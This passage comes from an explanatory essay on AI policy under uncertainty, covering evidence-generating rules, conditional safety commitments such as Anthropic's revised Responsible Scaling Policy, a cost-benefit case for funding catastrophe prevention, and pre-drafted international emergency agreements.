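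Bommasani's group also wanted legal protection for outside researchers. Researchers often have to get around a model's safeguards to find out whether someone could misuse it. Companies' terms of service usually forbid this, so researchers risk losing access or being sued. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise recommended policies that generate evidence. Later that year California passed Senate Bill 53, which consists mostly of process rules.

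The two groups of researchers agree on much, and disagree mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it imposes firm limits. Their agreement also suggests judging anyone who asks for more evidence by whether they support the measures that would produce it. However, reporting rules don't remove the danger in the meantime. In the invented example, they would shorten the study, but the government would still have to decide whether to take the precaution while it waited.

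### Committing now to act later

People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. In the example, both camps of experts could accept a rule that the government will pay for the precaution if the study confirms the 5 per cent figure. Without that rule, they might spend two years after the study arguing about the response, which would add 5 to the expected cost.

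Many AI companies have written commitments of this kind. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Chinese regulators require such policies, which it compares to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes.

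The main weakness of a conditional commitment is that the party it binds may be free to change it. Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a policy with such a commitment, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that promise in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

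Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. By the time longer studies ended, more powerful models were available. The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but this had mostly not happened. It also could not provide some of the later safeguards alone. According to a RAND report, protecting a model from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

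The other reason was competition. An executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and none will stop if they all act on it.

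Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it can't make a strong case that the model is safe, but only while it has clear evidence of a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have made those models safe. It publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months.

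Critics saw Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company would no longer hold back a potentially unsafe model "if someone else did it first". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had already answered this objection in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself not to change course.

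Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. They preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they worried that other companies would weaken their own policies, and noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

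Anthropic also used its power to revise the policy before 2026. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Some later changes tightened the policy. In April 2026, the company gave the trust that helps govern it the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. By July, the version history listed nine versions of the policy in under three years.

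Laws can make such commitments firmer. Zhang and colleagues note that California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and that New York's RAISE Act will do the same. But each company still writes its own framework, so a cautious lawyer could advise it to promise very little. It would help if an outside party decided whether a threshold had been reached, and if changes that weaken a framework took effect only after a year, so that a company could not loosen a rule just before the rule applied. Even a trigger that several parties share can fail if nobody has to obey it, as happened in 2025 when the space agencies set aside their own threshold for planning an asteroid mission.

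### Whether prevention already pays

Some spending may be justified whichever experts are right. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes under the cost-benefit rules its agencies already apply to transport and pollution. They make this case without counting the value of future generations existing.

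Shulman and Thornley start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a chance of about 1.85 per cent per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

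Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the reduction saves 181,500 American lives on average in a population of 330 million. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays at the start and benefits only after ten years. Discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

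Nobody has measured the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by imagining 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. By their figures, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.062 points. That is about a thirtieth of the total risk if the total is 1.85 per cent, but a third if the total is ten times smaller, and a reduction that large is much harder to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the estimate for AI altogether.

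The argument is stronger for pandemics because the harm can be estimated from one that has already happened. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, reducing its yearly chance from 1 to 0.8 per cent is worth $32 billion a year, more than the programme's pandemic measures would cost. The size of that reduction is still a guess.

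The AI measures have no such record, but they would cost up to $10 billion, a small part of the programme. By the same arithmetic, their benefits would cover their cost if they had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is a good argument for funding safety research, but not for halting AI development, which would cost far more and need much better evidence.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

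Governments that can't agree to act now can still write down what they would do in an emergency. They often act quickly after a disaster, but then have little time to negotiate. Chatham House therefore recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements on AI in advance. It cites as a precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The United States had led the drafting of a full text, which was ready years before enough governments supported it.

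Such a draft should settle the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to enforce them. It should have separate parts, so that governments can use those that suit the crisis and amend them later, and it should rely on existing enforcement bodies as far as possible. Chatham House also wants governments to prepare emergency powers that start automatically under conditions fixed in advance. Officials could then demand data from a company or temporarily restrict a system, subject to court review. International organisations can write their own emergency procedures without waiting for a treaty.

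The Kigali precedent is weaker than it looks because it did not involve a sudden emergency. It suggests that a draft saves time once governments want to act, but not that it makes them willing to act. Chatham House accepts that using a draft would still depend on political will at the time. Governments may also prepare for the wrong crisis, as Britain did when it planned for influenza, though dividing the draft into separate parts reduces that danger.

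Governments could choose a trigger that comes before a disaster, such as a near miss or a particular test result, but they would then have to agree in advance on who runs the test and how to interpret the result.
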